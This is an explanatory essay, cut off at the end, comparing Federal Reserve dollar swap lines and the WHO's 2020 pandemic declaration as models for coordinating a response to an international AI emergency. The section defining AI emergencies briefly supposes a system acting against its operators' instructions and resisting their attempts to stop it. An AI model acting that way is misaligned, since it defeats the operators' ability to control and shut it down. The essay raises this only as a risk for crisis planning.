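# Cross-border crisis coordination: Federal Reserve swap lines, the WHO pandemic declaration and an international AI emergency

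## Two responses to crises that crossed borders

On 11 March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency for health, called the spread of COVID-19 a pandemic. On Sunday 15 March, the Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States, and five other central banks made emergency loans of dollars cheaper in response to a financial panic that the disease had set off.

The Federal Reserve's swap lines and the World Health Organization's pandemic declaration were both attempts at cross-border crisis coordination, which means getting institutions in several countries to act on a danger that none of them can contain alone. An emergency caused by an artificial intelligence (AI) system could require the same kind of coordination. No institution has long experience with such emergencies, so the older cases can help show what works and what fails.

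By 11 March 2020, the WHO (2020) had counted more than 118,000 cases of COVID-19 in 114 countries and 4,291 deaths. The agency's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said he was alarmed by both the spread of the virus and the "alarming levels of inaction". *WHO characterizes COVID-19 as a pandemic* (2020), published by the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), the WHO's office for the Americas, also quotes him as saying that using the word "pandemic" changed neither what the WHO was doing nor what countries should do. The WHO had already raised its formal alarm, a "public health emergency of international concern" (PHEIC), on 30 January, almost six weeks earlier.

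The central banks' announcement changed more than the WHO's pandemic declaration did. The central banks of Canada, the United Kingdom, Japan, the euro area and Switzerland already had swap lines with the Federal Reserve, which let them borrow dollars for a fixed time against their own currencies. The Federal Reserve's *Coordinated Central Bank Action to Enhance the Provision of U.S. Dollar Liquidity* (2020) announced that the six central banks would cut the interest rate on these loans by a quarter of a percentage point. Those that regularly lent dollars to their own banks would also offer 84-day loans, in addition to the one-week loans they already offered. The new terms took effect in the week beginning the next day. Wells (2024), in *The Fed's Dollar Liquidity Swap Lines*, puts the loans outstanding at nearly $450 billion by the end of April. By summer, dollars were flowing normally again.

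### Why banks outside the United States owe dollars

Banks outside the United States take on dollar debts because they serve customers who need dollars. The Committee on the Global Financial System, a group of central bankers, explains this demand in *US dollar funding* (2020). The United States accounts for only about a tenth of world trade, but traders invoice about half of it in dollars, so even firms that never deal with an American need dollars. Borrowers like dollar markets because they are large and have many lenders. Investors abroad also borrow dollars to buy dollar assets, such as US government bonds.

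Banks headquartered outside the United States owed $13 trillion in dollar debt at the end of 2019, according to *Global banks' dollar funding needs and central bank swap lines* (Aldasoro, Ehlers and colleagues, 2020), a paper written for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. Offices outside the United States carried 78% of that debt. Those offices cannot borrow from the Federal Reserve against collateral, as a foreign bank's American affiliate can. Companies, governments and other non-bank borrowers outside the United States also owed $14.7 trillion in dollar debt at the end of March 2026, according to the BIS.

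The danger comes more from the timing of the debt than from its size. Suppose a Japanese bank lends $100 million to a shipping company for seven years. The bank has few depositors who hold dollars, so it borrows the $100 million from professional lenders for a month, then borrows again each month to repay the last loan, which bankers call rolling over the debt. This works until a panic, when everyone who has dollars prefers to keep them. The bank must then repay $100 million within weeks, but the shipping company's loan isn't due for years. The bank may be solvent, meaning its assets are worth more than its debts, but it is short of cash in dollars.

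*Dollar Funding Fragility and non-US Global Banks* (Bacchetta, Davis and van Wincoop, 2026) identifies 22 such squeezes among large banks in 14 countries between 2003 and 2022. In each, the dollar debts of a country's banks shrank by more than a tenth. In a typical episode, the banks' short-term dollar borrowing from professional lenders fell by close to 20%, while ordinary customers' deposits barely moved.

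A central bank usually helps a bank that is short of cash by lending it newly created money. The Bank of Japan can create yen but not dollars, so it can supply only the dollars it holds in its reserves, as Brookings' *What are Federal Reserve swap lines?* explains. If commercial banks instead sell their dollar assets in a hurry to raise cash, they can disrupt the markets for those assets and drive up dollar interest rates. Yen loans are a poor substitute for dollar loans, because the banks would have to exchange the yen for dollars in the same market where dollars have run short. Bacchetta and colleagues find that loans in the home currency do help banks keep lending dollars, but can also raise the swap basis, the extra cost of obtaining dollars through the currency market compared with borrowing them directly.

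That leaves the Federal Reserve, the only institution that can create dollars. A lender of last resort lends to solvent borrowers who are short of cash in a panic, when nobody else will. The classic rules for such lending come from nineteenth-century Britain, above all from Walter Bagehot's *Lombard Street* (1873). According to Humphrey's *Lender of Last Resort*, the central bank makes emergency loans to sound banks, against good collateral and at a penalty rate. Requiring soundness and collateral protects the lender from propping up bankrupt banks, and the penalty rate discourages banks that could borrow elsewhere. Ideally, Humphrey adds, the central bank never has to lend, because people stop rushing to get cash once they trust that it will be available.

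The Federal Reserve acts as lender of last resort to banks at home, and through swap lines it does so indirectly abroad. It lends to a foreign central bank, which lends to its own commercial banks and bears the loss if one of them fails to repay. The lines are meant to help the United States as well as other countries. In their March 2020 announcement, the six central banks called the lines a "liquidity backstop", meaning a source of funds available when normal sources fail, and said that it would protect credit to households and businesses "both domestically and abroad".

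It is harder to say how much disaster the lines prevent. In a model by Bacchetta and colleagues, most dollar squeezes raise a bank's risk of default only modestly, and swap lines help most against very large shocks, which can otherwise end in a bank run. They point out that few big banks outside the United States have failed in recent decades, which fits the model. But the Federal Reserve was lending through swap lines during several of the worst squeezes, so the lines may be part of the reason so few banks failed.

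### What the WHO can and cannot do

The WHO was founded in 1948 and is based in Geneva. Only states can join. Their delegations meet in the World Health Assembly, which sets the agency's policies, approves its budget and appoints the Director-General (WHO, *World Health Assembly*). Directors-General may therefore need to criticize the governments that appoint them.

In a health emergency, the WHO works under the International Health Regulations (IHR), the binding treaty rules on reporting and responding to disease events that may cross borders. The treaty requires governments to report certain events but does not require them to follow the WHO's advice. After the Director-General declares an emergency, the WHO issues "temporary recommendations", which the regulations define as "non-binding advice" in the text reproduced by PAHO (2023).

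Governments have wanted to limit the WHO's powers. After COVID-19 they negotiated a new pandemic agreement, and the draft text in Devex's *Is the pandemic treaty a UN power grab?* rules out any WHO authority to order travel bans, vaccination mandates or lockdowns. The member states adopted the agreement on 20 May 2025. Social media users soon claimed that it let the WHO impose all of these measures, which the Australian news agency AAP rebuts in *Pandemic Agreement falsehoods resurface following WHO vote*.

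Members can also leave. In *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026), the US health department (HHS) reported that the country had done so on 22 January 2026, and blamed the WHO's "mishandling" of the pandemic. In its reply, the WHO (2026) referred only to a "notification of withdrawal", which its governing bodies had yet to consider. RNZ (2026), New Zealand's public broadcaster, quoted the agency's defence that it had recommended masks, vaccines and physical distancing but never mandates or lockdowns. The WHO had an obvious interest in saying so, but it could not have imposed a lockdown even if it had recommended one.

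### What counts as an AI emergency

An AI emergency is a sudden event involving an AI system whose danger crosses borders and calls for a response within hours to weeks. This definition excludes slow harms, such as gradual job losses to automation, which may be just as serious but give governments time to legislate. It includes emergencies with any cause. Criminals might use a model to break into hospital networks in a dozen countries, a widely used model might develop a fault that disrupts thousands of businesses on the same morning, or a system might act against its operators' instructions and resist their attempts to stop it.

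Many AI accidents are not international emergencies. If one hospital's AI software misidentifies which patients are urgent, the hospital and its regulator can deal with the problem without notifying foreign governments.

The danger can cross borders because little about an AI system ties it to one place. A company in one country may run its model in data centres in a second and sell access to customers in fifty more, so a flaw in the model reaches all of them at once. An attacker can use a model against a computer network on another continent. A trained model can also be copied, because it consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that fit in computer files. Anyone with the files and enough computing power can run the model, and the government of the country that produced it cannot recall the copies.

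Some AI emergencies look like the dollar shortage, which one institution could remedy, while others look more like a virus, which nearly every government has to fight on its own territory.

### Five parts of a response

A response to a crisis that crosses borders has five working parts, and any of them can fail while the others work.

1. Noticing the danger. Somebody has to see the trouble and tell people who can act on it. In March 2020 the premium on dollars in the currency market jumped, which Wells calls a key sign of worsening conditions, and traders and central bankers could watch it happen. A new virus appears first in a few hospital wards, and the rest of the world depends on local doctors and officials to report it.
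2. Deciding that it is an emergency. For swap lines the decision belongs to the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), a body within the Federal Reserve. For disease it belongs to the WHO's Director-General, who first hears a committee of outside experts.
3. Holding the means to act. The Federal Reserve creates the dollars it lends. The WHO has had a recent two-year budget of about $6.8 billion, a small fraction of what the swap lines paid out in seven weeks, and the hospitals, laboratories and border posts belong to governments.
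4. Choosing who gets help. The Federal Reserve opened swap lines to 14 foreign central banks in 2020, and most of the world's central banks had none. In an epidemic the same question arises over masks, tests and vaccines.
5. Getting others to comply. The Federal Reserve needed foreign central banks to pass the dollars on, which they were eager to do. The WHO needed governments to test, trace and isolate people at great expense, many of them before they had seen a single death.

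An obvious objection to comparing these two cases is that lending money and declaring an emergency are different acts. A lender offers something the borrower badly wants, while the WHO, in declaring an emergency, asks governments to do things they would rather avoid. A credible promise of cash can also end a panic, because a panic consists partly of people's expectations, but a promise cannot slow a virus. Concluding that the Federal Reserve was quick and the WHO slow is therefore somewhat misleading, since one provided help and the other gave a warning.

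Wells correctly writes that the Federal Reserve acted "within days of the pandemic declaration", but 11 March is a strange date to count from. The WHO had been following the outbreak since the turn of the year and had raised its formal alarm in January. The Federal Reserve was changing the price of an arrangement that it had first set up in 2007 and had kept permanently open since 2013, so counting four days from the declaration leaves out the years it took to build that arrangement.

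The objection is sound, and it rules out a single verdict on which institution did better. The comparison must go part by part, because each of the five parts raises a question that applies to both dollars and disease. One of these parts is compliance. Brazil, Canada, New Zealand and Sweden had swap lines in 2020 but never drew on them, and no other country was worse off as a result. A government that ignores advice on containing a virus, however, may export infections to its neighbours. Comparing response times would miss that difference, which could matter a great deal with AI. A company might notice a dangerous fault within minutes and shut down its own servers within the hour, while copies of the same model kept running in countries whose governments had heard nothing about the fault.

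## How a Federal Reserve swap line works

When the European Central Bank (ECB), which issues the euro, borrows dollars from the Federal Reserve, they agree on two currency trades at once. The ECB sells euros for dollars today and promises to buy back the same number of euros on a fixed date at the same exchange rate. Together, the trades amount to a loan of dollars against euros. The New York Fed, the regional bank within the Federal Reserve, carries out these trades. The Federal Reserve has published the contracts, and the New York Fed's *U.S. Dollar-Euro Swap Agreement* (2014) is a few pages long.

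### One loan from start to finish

To borrow through a swap line, a foreign central bank usually first holds a dollar auction for commercial banks on a schedule that the Federal Reserve has approved in advance. It then adds up the bids and asks the Fed for the total (Choi, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021, *The Fed's Central Bank Swap Lines and FIMA Repo Facility*). In the euro area, Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, announces the auction at 9:15 a.m., takes bids until 9:45 and publishes the result at 10:50, according to the timetable in its *Foreign currency transactions US dollar tenders*. The word "auction" is slightly misleading, because the ECB fixes the interest rate beforehand and lends each bank everything it bids for, as long as the bank has enough collateral.

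The ECB must give the New York Fed one business day's notice, or notice by 8 a.m. New York time for an overnight loan that same day. The two central banks agree on the amount, dates, exchange rate and fee, and confirm them over SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments. The lending central bank can refuse a request even on a line that is always open, according to the Federal Reserve's *Frequently asked questions*.

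Suppose euro-area banks bid to borrow $10 billion for 84 days, and a euro costs $1.10. On the starting day, the New York Fed adds $10 billion to the ECB's account in New York, and the ECB adds about €9.09 billion ($10 billion divided by 1.10) to the New York Fed's account in Frankfurt. Each central bank creates its own currency by crediting the other's account. The ECB then lends the dollars to the banks, and they move to the American account of the bank that clears each borrower's dollar payments, as the Federal Reserve's *Central bank liquidity swaps* explains.

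The Federal Reserve earns no interest on the €9.09 billion and has committed not to lend or invest it. Lending or investing the euros would add money to the euro area's banking system, and the ECB would have to offset that to keep control of its interest rates.

After 84 days, the commercial banks repay their dollars with interest and get their collateral back. The ECB returns $10 billion to the New York Fed and pays a fee, and the New York Fed returns the €9.09 billion.

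The fee depends on the overnight index rate, a fixed rate that traders accept in exchange for whatever the overnight interest rate turns out to be over the period. It is roughly the market's forecast of the average overnight rate, with very little added for risk. Since March 2020 the Federal Reserve has charged the index rate plus 0.25 percentage points. If the index rate is 0.10%, the ECB owes:

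fee = $10 billion × (0.10% + 0.25%) × 84/360 ≈ $8.2 million

The same loan would have cost more in earlier years. The New York Fed's *U.S. Dollar-Euro Swap Agreement* (2010) set a minimum rate of the index rate plus one percentage point, at which the loan would have cost $25.7 million. The central banks cut the margin to half a percentage point in November 2011, which would have lowered the cost to $14 million. The 2014 contract sets no rate and has the two sides agree on one for each loan. They can therefore change the price without amending the contract, which leaves them one less thing to negotiate during a crisis.

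The ECB normally passes the fee on to the banks and makes no profit. Few banks want the money in calm markets. At the auction on 17 June 2026, two banks borrowed a total of $34 million for a week at 3.88%, paying about $25,700 in interest, according to the ECB's *Tender Operation* (2026). According to Brookings, the ECB drew $36.3 billion for the same length of time on 18 March 2020, roughly a thousand times as much. The New York Fed occasionally makes small test trades with its partners so that the accounts and staff are ready for a large request.

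### Who carries the risk

Suppose the euro falls from $1.10 to $1.00 during the 84 days. The New York Fed's €9.09 billion would then be worth only $9.09 billion in the market, but the ECB must still pay $10 billion to get those euros back. Neither central bank gains or loses on the principal, whichever way the exchange rate moves, because both trades use the original rate.

The foreign central bank bears the loss if a commercial bank fails to repay, because the Federal Reserve has no contract with the commercial bank. The ECB decides which banks may borrow and what collateral they must supply. If one of them defaults, the ECB still owes the New York Fed the full amount. To repay it, the ECB would have to sell the bank's collateral and buy dollars with the proceeds.

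The exchange rate matters again at that point because much of the collateral is in euros. The ECB therefore requires more collateral than it would for a loan in euros. In 2008 it added a margin of 17% to its usual safety discounts. By May 2010 the margin was 12% on one-week loans and 20% on 84-day loans, according to terms reprinted by the news agency MNI (2010). A bank borrowing $110 million for 84 days at $1.10 per euro would owe the equivalent of €100 million, so it would need collateral worth about €120 million after the usual discounts. If the euro fell to $1.00 and the bank failed, the ECB would need €110 million to buy the missing dollars, which the collateral would cover. The collateral would fall short only if the euro dropped below about $0.92.

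The ECB later tightened this further. In 2008 it converted the loan's value into euros once, at the start. Under the rules set out by Luxembourg's central bank (BCL, 2018), the central bank repeats the conversion every week for loans of more than eight days, and a bank whose collateral has become too small may have to add to it.

If the ECB itself did not pay, the 2014 contract would roll any shortfall over into a new overnight loan at the same exchange rate and interest rate. The New York Fed could also cancel the debt against the euros it holds, valued at the current market rate. With the euro at $1.00, it would be about $0.9 billion short on a $10 billion loan. The Federal Reserve therefore carries some exchange-rate risk, but only if a central bank defaults. Bahaj and Reis (2021), in *Central Bank Swap Lines*, call its credit risk negligible because the borrower is a central bank with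 its reputation at stake. The Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19* (2020), a briefing for the US Congress, notes that the Federal Reserve had reported no losses on the programme.

This division of labour is practical because the ECB and its member central banks already lend to euro-area banks every week and know what their collateral is worth. If the Federal Reserve lent to those banks directly, it would have to learn all of that during a crisis. With a swap line, it has to judge only one borrower, the ECB, which it has known for decades.

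### What dollars cost in the currency market

A bank with euros can also get dollars privately, through a foreign exchange swap. This involves the same two trades as a central bank swap but is priced differently. A central bank swap uses one exchange rate for both trades and charges a separate fee. A private swap has no separate fee, and its cost is the gap between the spot rate, for exchanging money today, and the forward rate, which the two sides fix today for exchanging it back later.

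For example, a bank hands over €100 million at a spot rate of $1.1000 and receives $110 million. It agrees to buy the euros back in 84 days for $110.2 million, a forward rate of $1.1020. The bank therefore pays $200,000 to use $110 million for 84 days, or 0.78% a year. It also gives up any interest the euros would have earned in that time.

Choi and colleagues give a formula for the swap basis, which reads as follows once the brackets are arranged so that the percentages work out:

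basis = (360/d) × [ (F/S) × (1 + r€ × d/360) − 1 ] − r$

Here *S* is the spot rate and *F* the forward rate, both in dollars per euro, *d* is the number of days, and *r€* and *r$* are the overnight index rates in euros and dollars. With *r€* at zero and *r$* at 0.10%, the example gives 0.78% − 0.10%, a basis of 0.68 percentage points. In calm markets the basis is usually close to zero, because anyone who can borrow dollars cheaply will lend them to those paying more. Some traders quote the basis with the opposite sign, so a "very negative" basis in a newspaper may describe the same dollar shortage.

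### Why the swap line caps the price

The bank in the example pays 0.78%, or about $200,000, in the currency market. It would pay 0.35%, or about $90,000, at its central bank's dollar auction. A bank that can use the auction has no reason to pay the higher rate for long, and as banks move their borrowing to the auction, demand for dollars in the private market falls.

Banks that don't need dollars themselves also have a reason to bid. Such a bank can borrow $110 million from the ECB, lend it through a private swap, and leave the €100 million it receives on deposit at the ECB. After 84 days it collects $110.2 million, repays the ECB with interest, and keeps about $110,000. It has taken almost no risk, since it knew both exchange rates at the outset. In general terms, it earns the index rate plus the basis and pays the index rate plus 0.25 points:

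profit rate = (r$ + basis) − (r$ + 0.25%) = basis − 0.25%

The trade is profitable whenever the basis exceeds 0.25 points. Banks making the trade supply more dollars to the private market, which pushes the basis down until the profit disappears. In the example, the forward rate would have to fall from $1.1020 to about $1.1009 to eliminate the profit.

Bahaj and Reis derive a more exact ceiling. The bank that lends out dollars has to put its euros somewhere, and the central bank may pay less on deposits than the overnight rate on which the euro index rate is based. Their ceiling therefore has two parts:

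basis ≤ (swap line rate − dollar index rate) + (home policy rate − home deposit rate)

If the ECB paid 0.10 percentage points less on deposits than its policy rate, the ceiling would be 0.35 percentage points instead of 0.25. The Federal Reserve sets the 0.25 points, and the foreign central bank sets the gap between its deposit rate and its policy rate.

A swap line can lower the price of dollars even for banks that never use it. In Bahaj and Reis's model, a bank bargains with a currency dealer but can always borrow at the swap-line auction instead. If supplying dollars costs the dealer 0.10 points above the index rate and the two have equal bargaining power, they settle halfway between the dealer's cost and the price of the swap line. The bank then pays a premium of 0.175 points when the line is priced at 0.25 points above the index rate, and 0.30 when it is priced at 0.50. The amount lent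 through a line therefore doesn't fully measure its effect. In a panic, though, the dealer's costs rise, and once they reach the price of the line, banks go to the auction in large numbers.

### Where the ceiling leaks

The argument above assumes that a bank can borrow freely at the auction, when it needs to and for as long as it needs, but many borrowers can't.

The timing of the auctions is one difficulty. Before March 2020 the central banks normally held dollar auctions only once a week, and Bahaj and Reis found that the basis could jump between auctions and drop on the day the next loans went out. The length of the loans also matters. A bank that can borrow dollars for a week still doesn't know what it will pay the week after, so one-week loans do less to hold down the price of borrowing dollars for three months.

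Collateral is another constraint. A bank in trouble may already have pledged its best assets elsewhere, and the extra margin for exchange-rate risk uses up the rest faster. Even a healthy bank may pass up the profitable trade described above, because borrowing dollars to lend them on enlarges its balance sheet, and regulators require more capital for a larger balance sheet. Bahaj and Reis show that such constraints give each bank its own ceiling.

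Some banks may also prefer to pay more in the market than let their rivals learn that they borrowed from a central bank. Bankers call this stigma. The ECB's published results give the number of bidders but not their names, and when there are only two, people may guess who they are. Stigma should weaken in a general panic, when borrowing from the central bank is a weaker sign of trouble at any one bank.

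The largest gap in a swap line's coverage is institutions that cannot bid for its dollars. The line caps what banks with access pay, but it can't make those banks lend the dollars on. A Japanese insurer that owns American bonds, for example, needs dollars through currency swaps, and if it can't bid at the auction, it must get them from a bank that can. Choi and colleagues report that in March 2020 banks covered their own needs and built up spare cash before lending to non-banks and smaller regional banks. The three-month basis stayed fairly high for some time, even though central banks were lending large amounts of dollars.

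Banks in countries without a swap line are even further removed from the Federal Reserve. They may be able to get dollars indirectly, because central banks also have agreements with one another. Bahaj, Fuchs and Reis, in *The global network of liquidity lines*, count 177 such lines at the end of 2025 and show that banks can get dollars through the network. However, each extra link requires another institution to be willing to lend.

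### Borrowing against Treasury bonds

Many central banks without a swap line own US government bonds, known as Treasury securities. They can sell these for dollars, but in March 2020 so many foreign institutions did so that the sales added to the turmoil in the bond market. The Federal Reserve responded with the FIMA repo facility, which is open to "foreign and international monetary authorities". In a repo, or repurchase agreement, the seller promises to buy the securities back, so the sale works as a loan secured by them.

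A central bank that keeps $20 billion of Treasuries at the New York Fed might need $5 billion for a week. Once the Federal Reserve has approved it as a user, it can request the loan at any time. The New York Fed checks and confirms the terms. The central bank then transfers Treasuries worth slightly more than the loan, perhaps $5.1 billion if the Federal Reserve values them at 98% of their market price, and receives $5 billion in its account. It can lend the dollars to its commercial banks, as with a swap line. A week later it repays the $5 billion with interest and gets its Treasuries back. At 3.88%, the rate at the ECB auction of June 2026, the interest would be about $3.8 million.

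The Hong Kong Monetary Authority, which has no swap line with the Federal Reserve, announced in April 2020 that it would borrow $10 billion through the Fed's FIMA repo facility, according to Cloud Y's *How to use the Fed's FIMA Repo* (2020). To borrow that much, Hong Kong had to own more than $10 billion of Treasuries already, whereas the ECB can borrow the same amount through its swap line by creating €9.09 billion. The repo facility therefore offers little to a country that holds few Treasuries.

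This is the safer of the two loans for the Federal Reserve. If the borrower doesn't repay, the Federal Reserve keeps American government bonds, whose value in dollars doesn't depend on an exchange rate. That makes it easier to admit more borrowers.

| | Swap line | FIMA repo facility |
|---|---|---|
| Collateral | The borrower's own currency, in an account at the borrowing central bank | US Treasuries, in the Federal Reserve's custody |
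| Counterparties | A few selected central banks | Most foreign monetary authorities with accounts at the New York Fed, after approval |
| Price | Index rate plus 0.25 points | For seven days, index rate plus 0.25 points; overnight, the minimum rate at the Federal Reserve's standing repo operations |
| Length | Up to 88 days, or as the two sides agree | Overnight or seven days |
| Limit | None fixed on standing lines; $30 billion or $60 billion on the temporary lines of 2020 | The borrower's Treasuries at the New York Fed, up to $60 billion |

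According to the *FIMA Repo Facility FAQs* (2020), which the Federal Reserve has since updated, the facility at first offered only overnight loans, at 0.25 percentage points above the interest rate the Fed paid banks on their reserves. The overnight price is now set by the Fed's standing repo operations, which are also a backstop for money markets, according to the New York Fed's *FAQs* (2025). The price has always been slightly above what private lenders charge in normal times, a mild version of Bagehot's penalty rate. Choi and colleagues found that few central banks had used the facility by 2021. They still think it helped, because a central bank that knows it can borrow against its bonds has less reason to sell them in a hurry.

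The $60 billion limit became a political issue in the summer of 2026. On 31 July the US and Japanese governments bought yen together to support the currency, and Japan said it planned to use the facility to pay for further purchases. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asked the Federal Reserve to raise the limit. According to Reuters' *US Treasury's Bessent* (2026), the argument for raising it is that the bond market has grown since the facility opened.

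*The FIMA Cap and the Fed's Balance Sheet* (2026), a post on the economics blog Money, Banking and Financial Markets, opposes the idea. Every FIMA loan creates new dollars, so a much higher limit would give a foreign government short-term control over the size of the Federal Reserve's balance sheet. The post also argues that the FOMC never meant the facility to finance currency purchases. However, Choi and colleagues, then at the New York Fed, listed such purchases among the expected uses in 2021, provided that the borrower was supporting its own currency. A staff paper can't settle what the committee intended, but it suggests that people close to the facility saw the possibility early on. The worry about control is stronger, because an approved FIMA user can draw up to its limit whenever it likes, while the Federal Reserve approves each swap separately. Japan had not tested this by mid-August.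 TMTPost (2026), a Chinese business news site, reported that the average amount on loan in the week to 12 August was zero.

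## What the Federal Reserve did in 2007–2010 and 2020

The Federal Reserve changed the terms of its swap lines on a Sunday in March 2020 and was lending dollars on the cheaper terms within days. It had taken far longer to set up the lines. Officials raised the idea of lending dollars to Europe in August 2007 and approved a small line in December. They removed the limits on the largest lines only in October 2008, four weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed.

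### Four months of hesitation

The trouble in 2007 began with American mortgages. European banks had bought large amounts of mortgage investments, partly with money they borrowed by issuing commercial paper, a short-term IOU that investors normally renew every few weeks. In August, investors could no longer tell which mortgage investments were sound, and many stopped renewing, so the banks tried to borrow dollars overnight instead.

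On 10 August 2007, Ben Bernanke, the Federal Reserve's chairman, held a telephone meeting of the FOMC. According to the transcript, *Conference Call of the Federal Open Market Committee on August 10, 2007*, foreign banks were paying about 6% for overnight dollars that morning, above the Fed's 5.25% target. The ECB had lent its banks €94.8 billion the day before and was lending another €61 billion. The Fed had put $43 billion into American money markets over the same two days. Jeffrey Lacker, president of the Richmond Fed, joked that "markets are working fine. The quantities just happen to be zero right now". Before ending the call, Bernanke listed what the Fed might do if things got worse, starting with a swap line to supply dollars to Europe.

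The FOMC approved a swap line 118 days later. The Fed already had a precedent from 2001. After the attacks of 11 September, it had let the ECB borrow up to $50 billion for thirty days, according to *Fed ECB move to increase liquidity*, an article in the Canadian trade newspaper Investment Executive.

Political concerns and an improving market held the committee back. On 18 September 2007 the staff proposed that the Fed auction loans to banks in the United States while lending dollars to the ECB and the Swiss National Bank. Several members said they could accept the swap lines, and most of the objections concerned the auctions (Federal Reserve, 2007, transcript). Eric Rosengren of the Boston Fed feared that the whole first auction might go to two troubled American mortgage lenders and three European banks. Richard Fisher of the Dallas Fed worried that the public would think the Fed was "bailing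 out the Europeans", and that small American banks, whose political support the Fed relied on, would resent the favour to large ones. Markets had also been recovering for about ten days, so Bernanke decided that the Fed did not have to act yet. Timothy Geithner of the New York Fed told colleagues who welcomed the delay not to wait too long.

The recovery ended in November. When the committee met by telephone on 6 December, Bernanke said that the Fed had wanted a swap line with the ECB for some time, but that the ECB had been unwilling except as part of a broader operation. The ECB would take the dollars only if the Fed also auctioned loans at home, according to the Federal Reserve's *Conference Call of the Federal Open Market Committee on December 6, 2007*. The ECB was therefore responsible for part of the delay. Sheets, Truman and Lowery (2018), in *The Federal Reserve's Swap Lines*, explain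 that the ECB wanted to appear to be helping the Fed with an American problem, not acting as a full partner against a global one.

William Poole of the St. Louis Fed asked what a swap line would give the ECB that it did not already have. The euro area's central banks held about $200 billion in foreign currency reserves, and the proposed line was for $20 billion. Nathan Sheets, then a Fed economist, replied that cooperation would give the Fed advance notice of the ECB's plans and make American interest rates easier to control. His reply gave reasons to coordinate but did little to show that the ECB needed to borrow. The committee approved the line by nine votes to one, with Poole dissenting. Five days later it added $4 billion for the Swiss National Bank. Poole dissented again, arguing that the Swiss had enough dollars of their own, according to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal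 Open Market Committee* (2007). The ECB (2007) scheduled its first dollar auction for 17 December and paid out the money on the 20th, almost nineteen weeks after Bernanke first raised the idea.

Poole's argument had merit for a $20 billion line. Sheets and his co-authors, who all worked on the crisis as Fed or Treasury officials and are defending their own side, reply that he misjudged how large the need would become. The ECB eventually drew more than $310 billion, well above its reserves. They also argue that reserves are a poor substitute for swap lines even when a country has enough of them. A central bank that sells Treasury bonds takes dollars from one part of the market to supply another, whereas the Fed adds new dollars. They add that relying on reserves gives every country a reason to hoard more of them after the crisis.

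### From $67 billion to no limit

By the time Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008, the Fed had raised the two lines to a combined $67 billion. The next day Bernanke asked the FOMC for temporary authority to "use swap lines as needed", according to Hedge Fund Alpha's *FOMC Transcript 2008 Released*. The committee agreed unanimously. Federal Reserve minutes show that the committee let its Foreign Currency Subcommittee, a small group that included Bernanke, enlarge the lines and open new ones until the end of January. Changes followed quickly, and the full committee no longer had to vote on each one.

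| Date | Change | Combined limit |
|---|---|---|
| December 2007 | ECB and Swiss National Bank | $24 billion |
| 15 September 2008 | The same two, after several increases | $67 billion |
| 18 September | Japan, the United Kingdom and Canada join | $247 billion |
| 24 September | Australia, Sweden, Norway and Denmark join | $277 billion |
| 26 September | Larger lines for the ECB and Switzerland | $290 billion |
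| 29 September | Larger lines for all nine | $620 billion |
| 13–14 October | No more limits for the ECB, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Japan | None for these four |
| 28–29 October | New Zealand, then Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and Singapore join | $30 billion each for the last four |

The Federal Reserve (2008) and five other central banks announced the 18 September increase in swap lines at three in the morning, Washington time, so the news reached European markets early in their day. A smaller increase followed eight days later, announced at two in the morning. Neither increase was enough, and on 29 September William Dudley, who ran the New York Fed's market operations, told the FOMC that "things are breaking, even with all the tools that we've rolled out". That day the central banks more than doubled the limits, according to an announcement quoted by beSpacific, a legal research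 blog. Two weeks later they removed the limits for the four largest users.

The Fed could not easily have offered unlimited swap lines in December 2007. Every dollar it lent abroad ended up in some bank's account at the Fed, and the extra money pushed down the overnight interest rate that the Fed was trying to hold steady. Dudley explained that month that if the Fed put in $20 billion through its auctions, it would have to take $20 billion out elsewhere. Doing this for hundreds of billions would have been very difficult. In early October 2008, Congress allowed the Fed to pay interest on the money banks kept with it, which gave them less reason to lend it out at very low rates. This change helped make the unlimited lines possible, although Congress did not vote on the lines themselves.

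Outstanding loans rose from $62 billion in mid-September to about $500 billion at the end of October and peaked in December. By then, according to Sheets and colleagues, Japan had drawn more than $125 billion, the United Kingdom $50 billion and Switzerland $16 billion. The loans made up about a quarter of the Fed's assets.

Published figures for the peak differ. Exante Data's *Fed swap lines during the 2020 global pandemic* puts it at $554 billion, the Congressional Research Service at $583 billion, and Choi and colleagues at $598 billion. Sheets and colleagues give "more than $580 billion", which fits the Congressional Research Service figure. Exante Data, a research firm, used month-end totals, and some borrowers had repaid by the end of December. The $583 billion comes from the Fed's weekly balance sheet. The New York Fed records each loan by the day, so $598 billion is probably a high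 point that fell between two weekly reports. The gap between those two figures is less than 3%, and none of these works explains it.

Borrowing fell almost as fast in the first half of 2009. Sheets and colleagues take this as a sign that the lines worked as a lender of last resort should, since banks stopped wanting expensive emergency money once they could borrow elsewhere. But they add in a footnote that the Fed charged more for swap-line dollars than for its ordinary loans to banks in the United States, so some foreign banks with American offices repaid the swap-line dollars and kept the ordinary loans. The decline therefore overstates how far the banks had recovered.

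The Fed closed all the lines on 1 February 2010. In May, as the euro area's debt crisis worsened, it reopened lines with the ECB and the central banks of the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Japan and Canada. Few banks used them until the winter of 2011–12, when loans averaged more than $100 billion. By then the central banks had halved the margin they charged. In October 2013 the six central banks made the arrangement permanent. At that point less than $1 billion was outstanding.

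### March 2020

When the pandemic reached financial markets, the Federal Reserve already had five swap lines open. Borrowing dollars through the currency market began to get more expensive at the end of February. By mid-March the premium had reached levels last seen in 2008, especially for banks and insurers exchanging yen for dollars. Companies everywhere wanted cash, and many drew on credit that banks had already promised them, a good deal of it from the American branches of foreign banks.

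On 15 March 2020 the Fed and its partners made the swap lines cheaper and the loans longer. On 19 March the Fed added temporary lines for nine more central banks, the same nine whose lines had ended in 2010. On 20 March the six central banks with permanent lines agreed to offer one-week dollar loans every day instead of once a week. On 31 March the Fed announced the FIMA repo facility.

Foreign central banks had already been selling Treasuries. Foreign official holdings fell by nearly $150 billion in March and another $70 billion in April, according to Choi and colleagues. In March, foreign official institutions also increased the cash they kept at the Fed overnight by nearly $70 billion. Central banks evidently did much of the selling to have dollars at hand in case they needed them.

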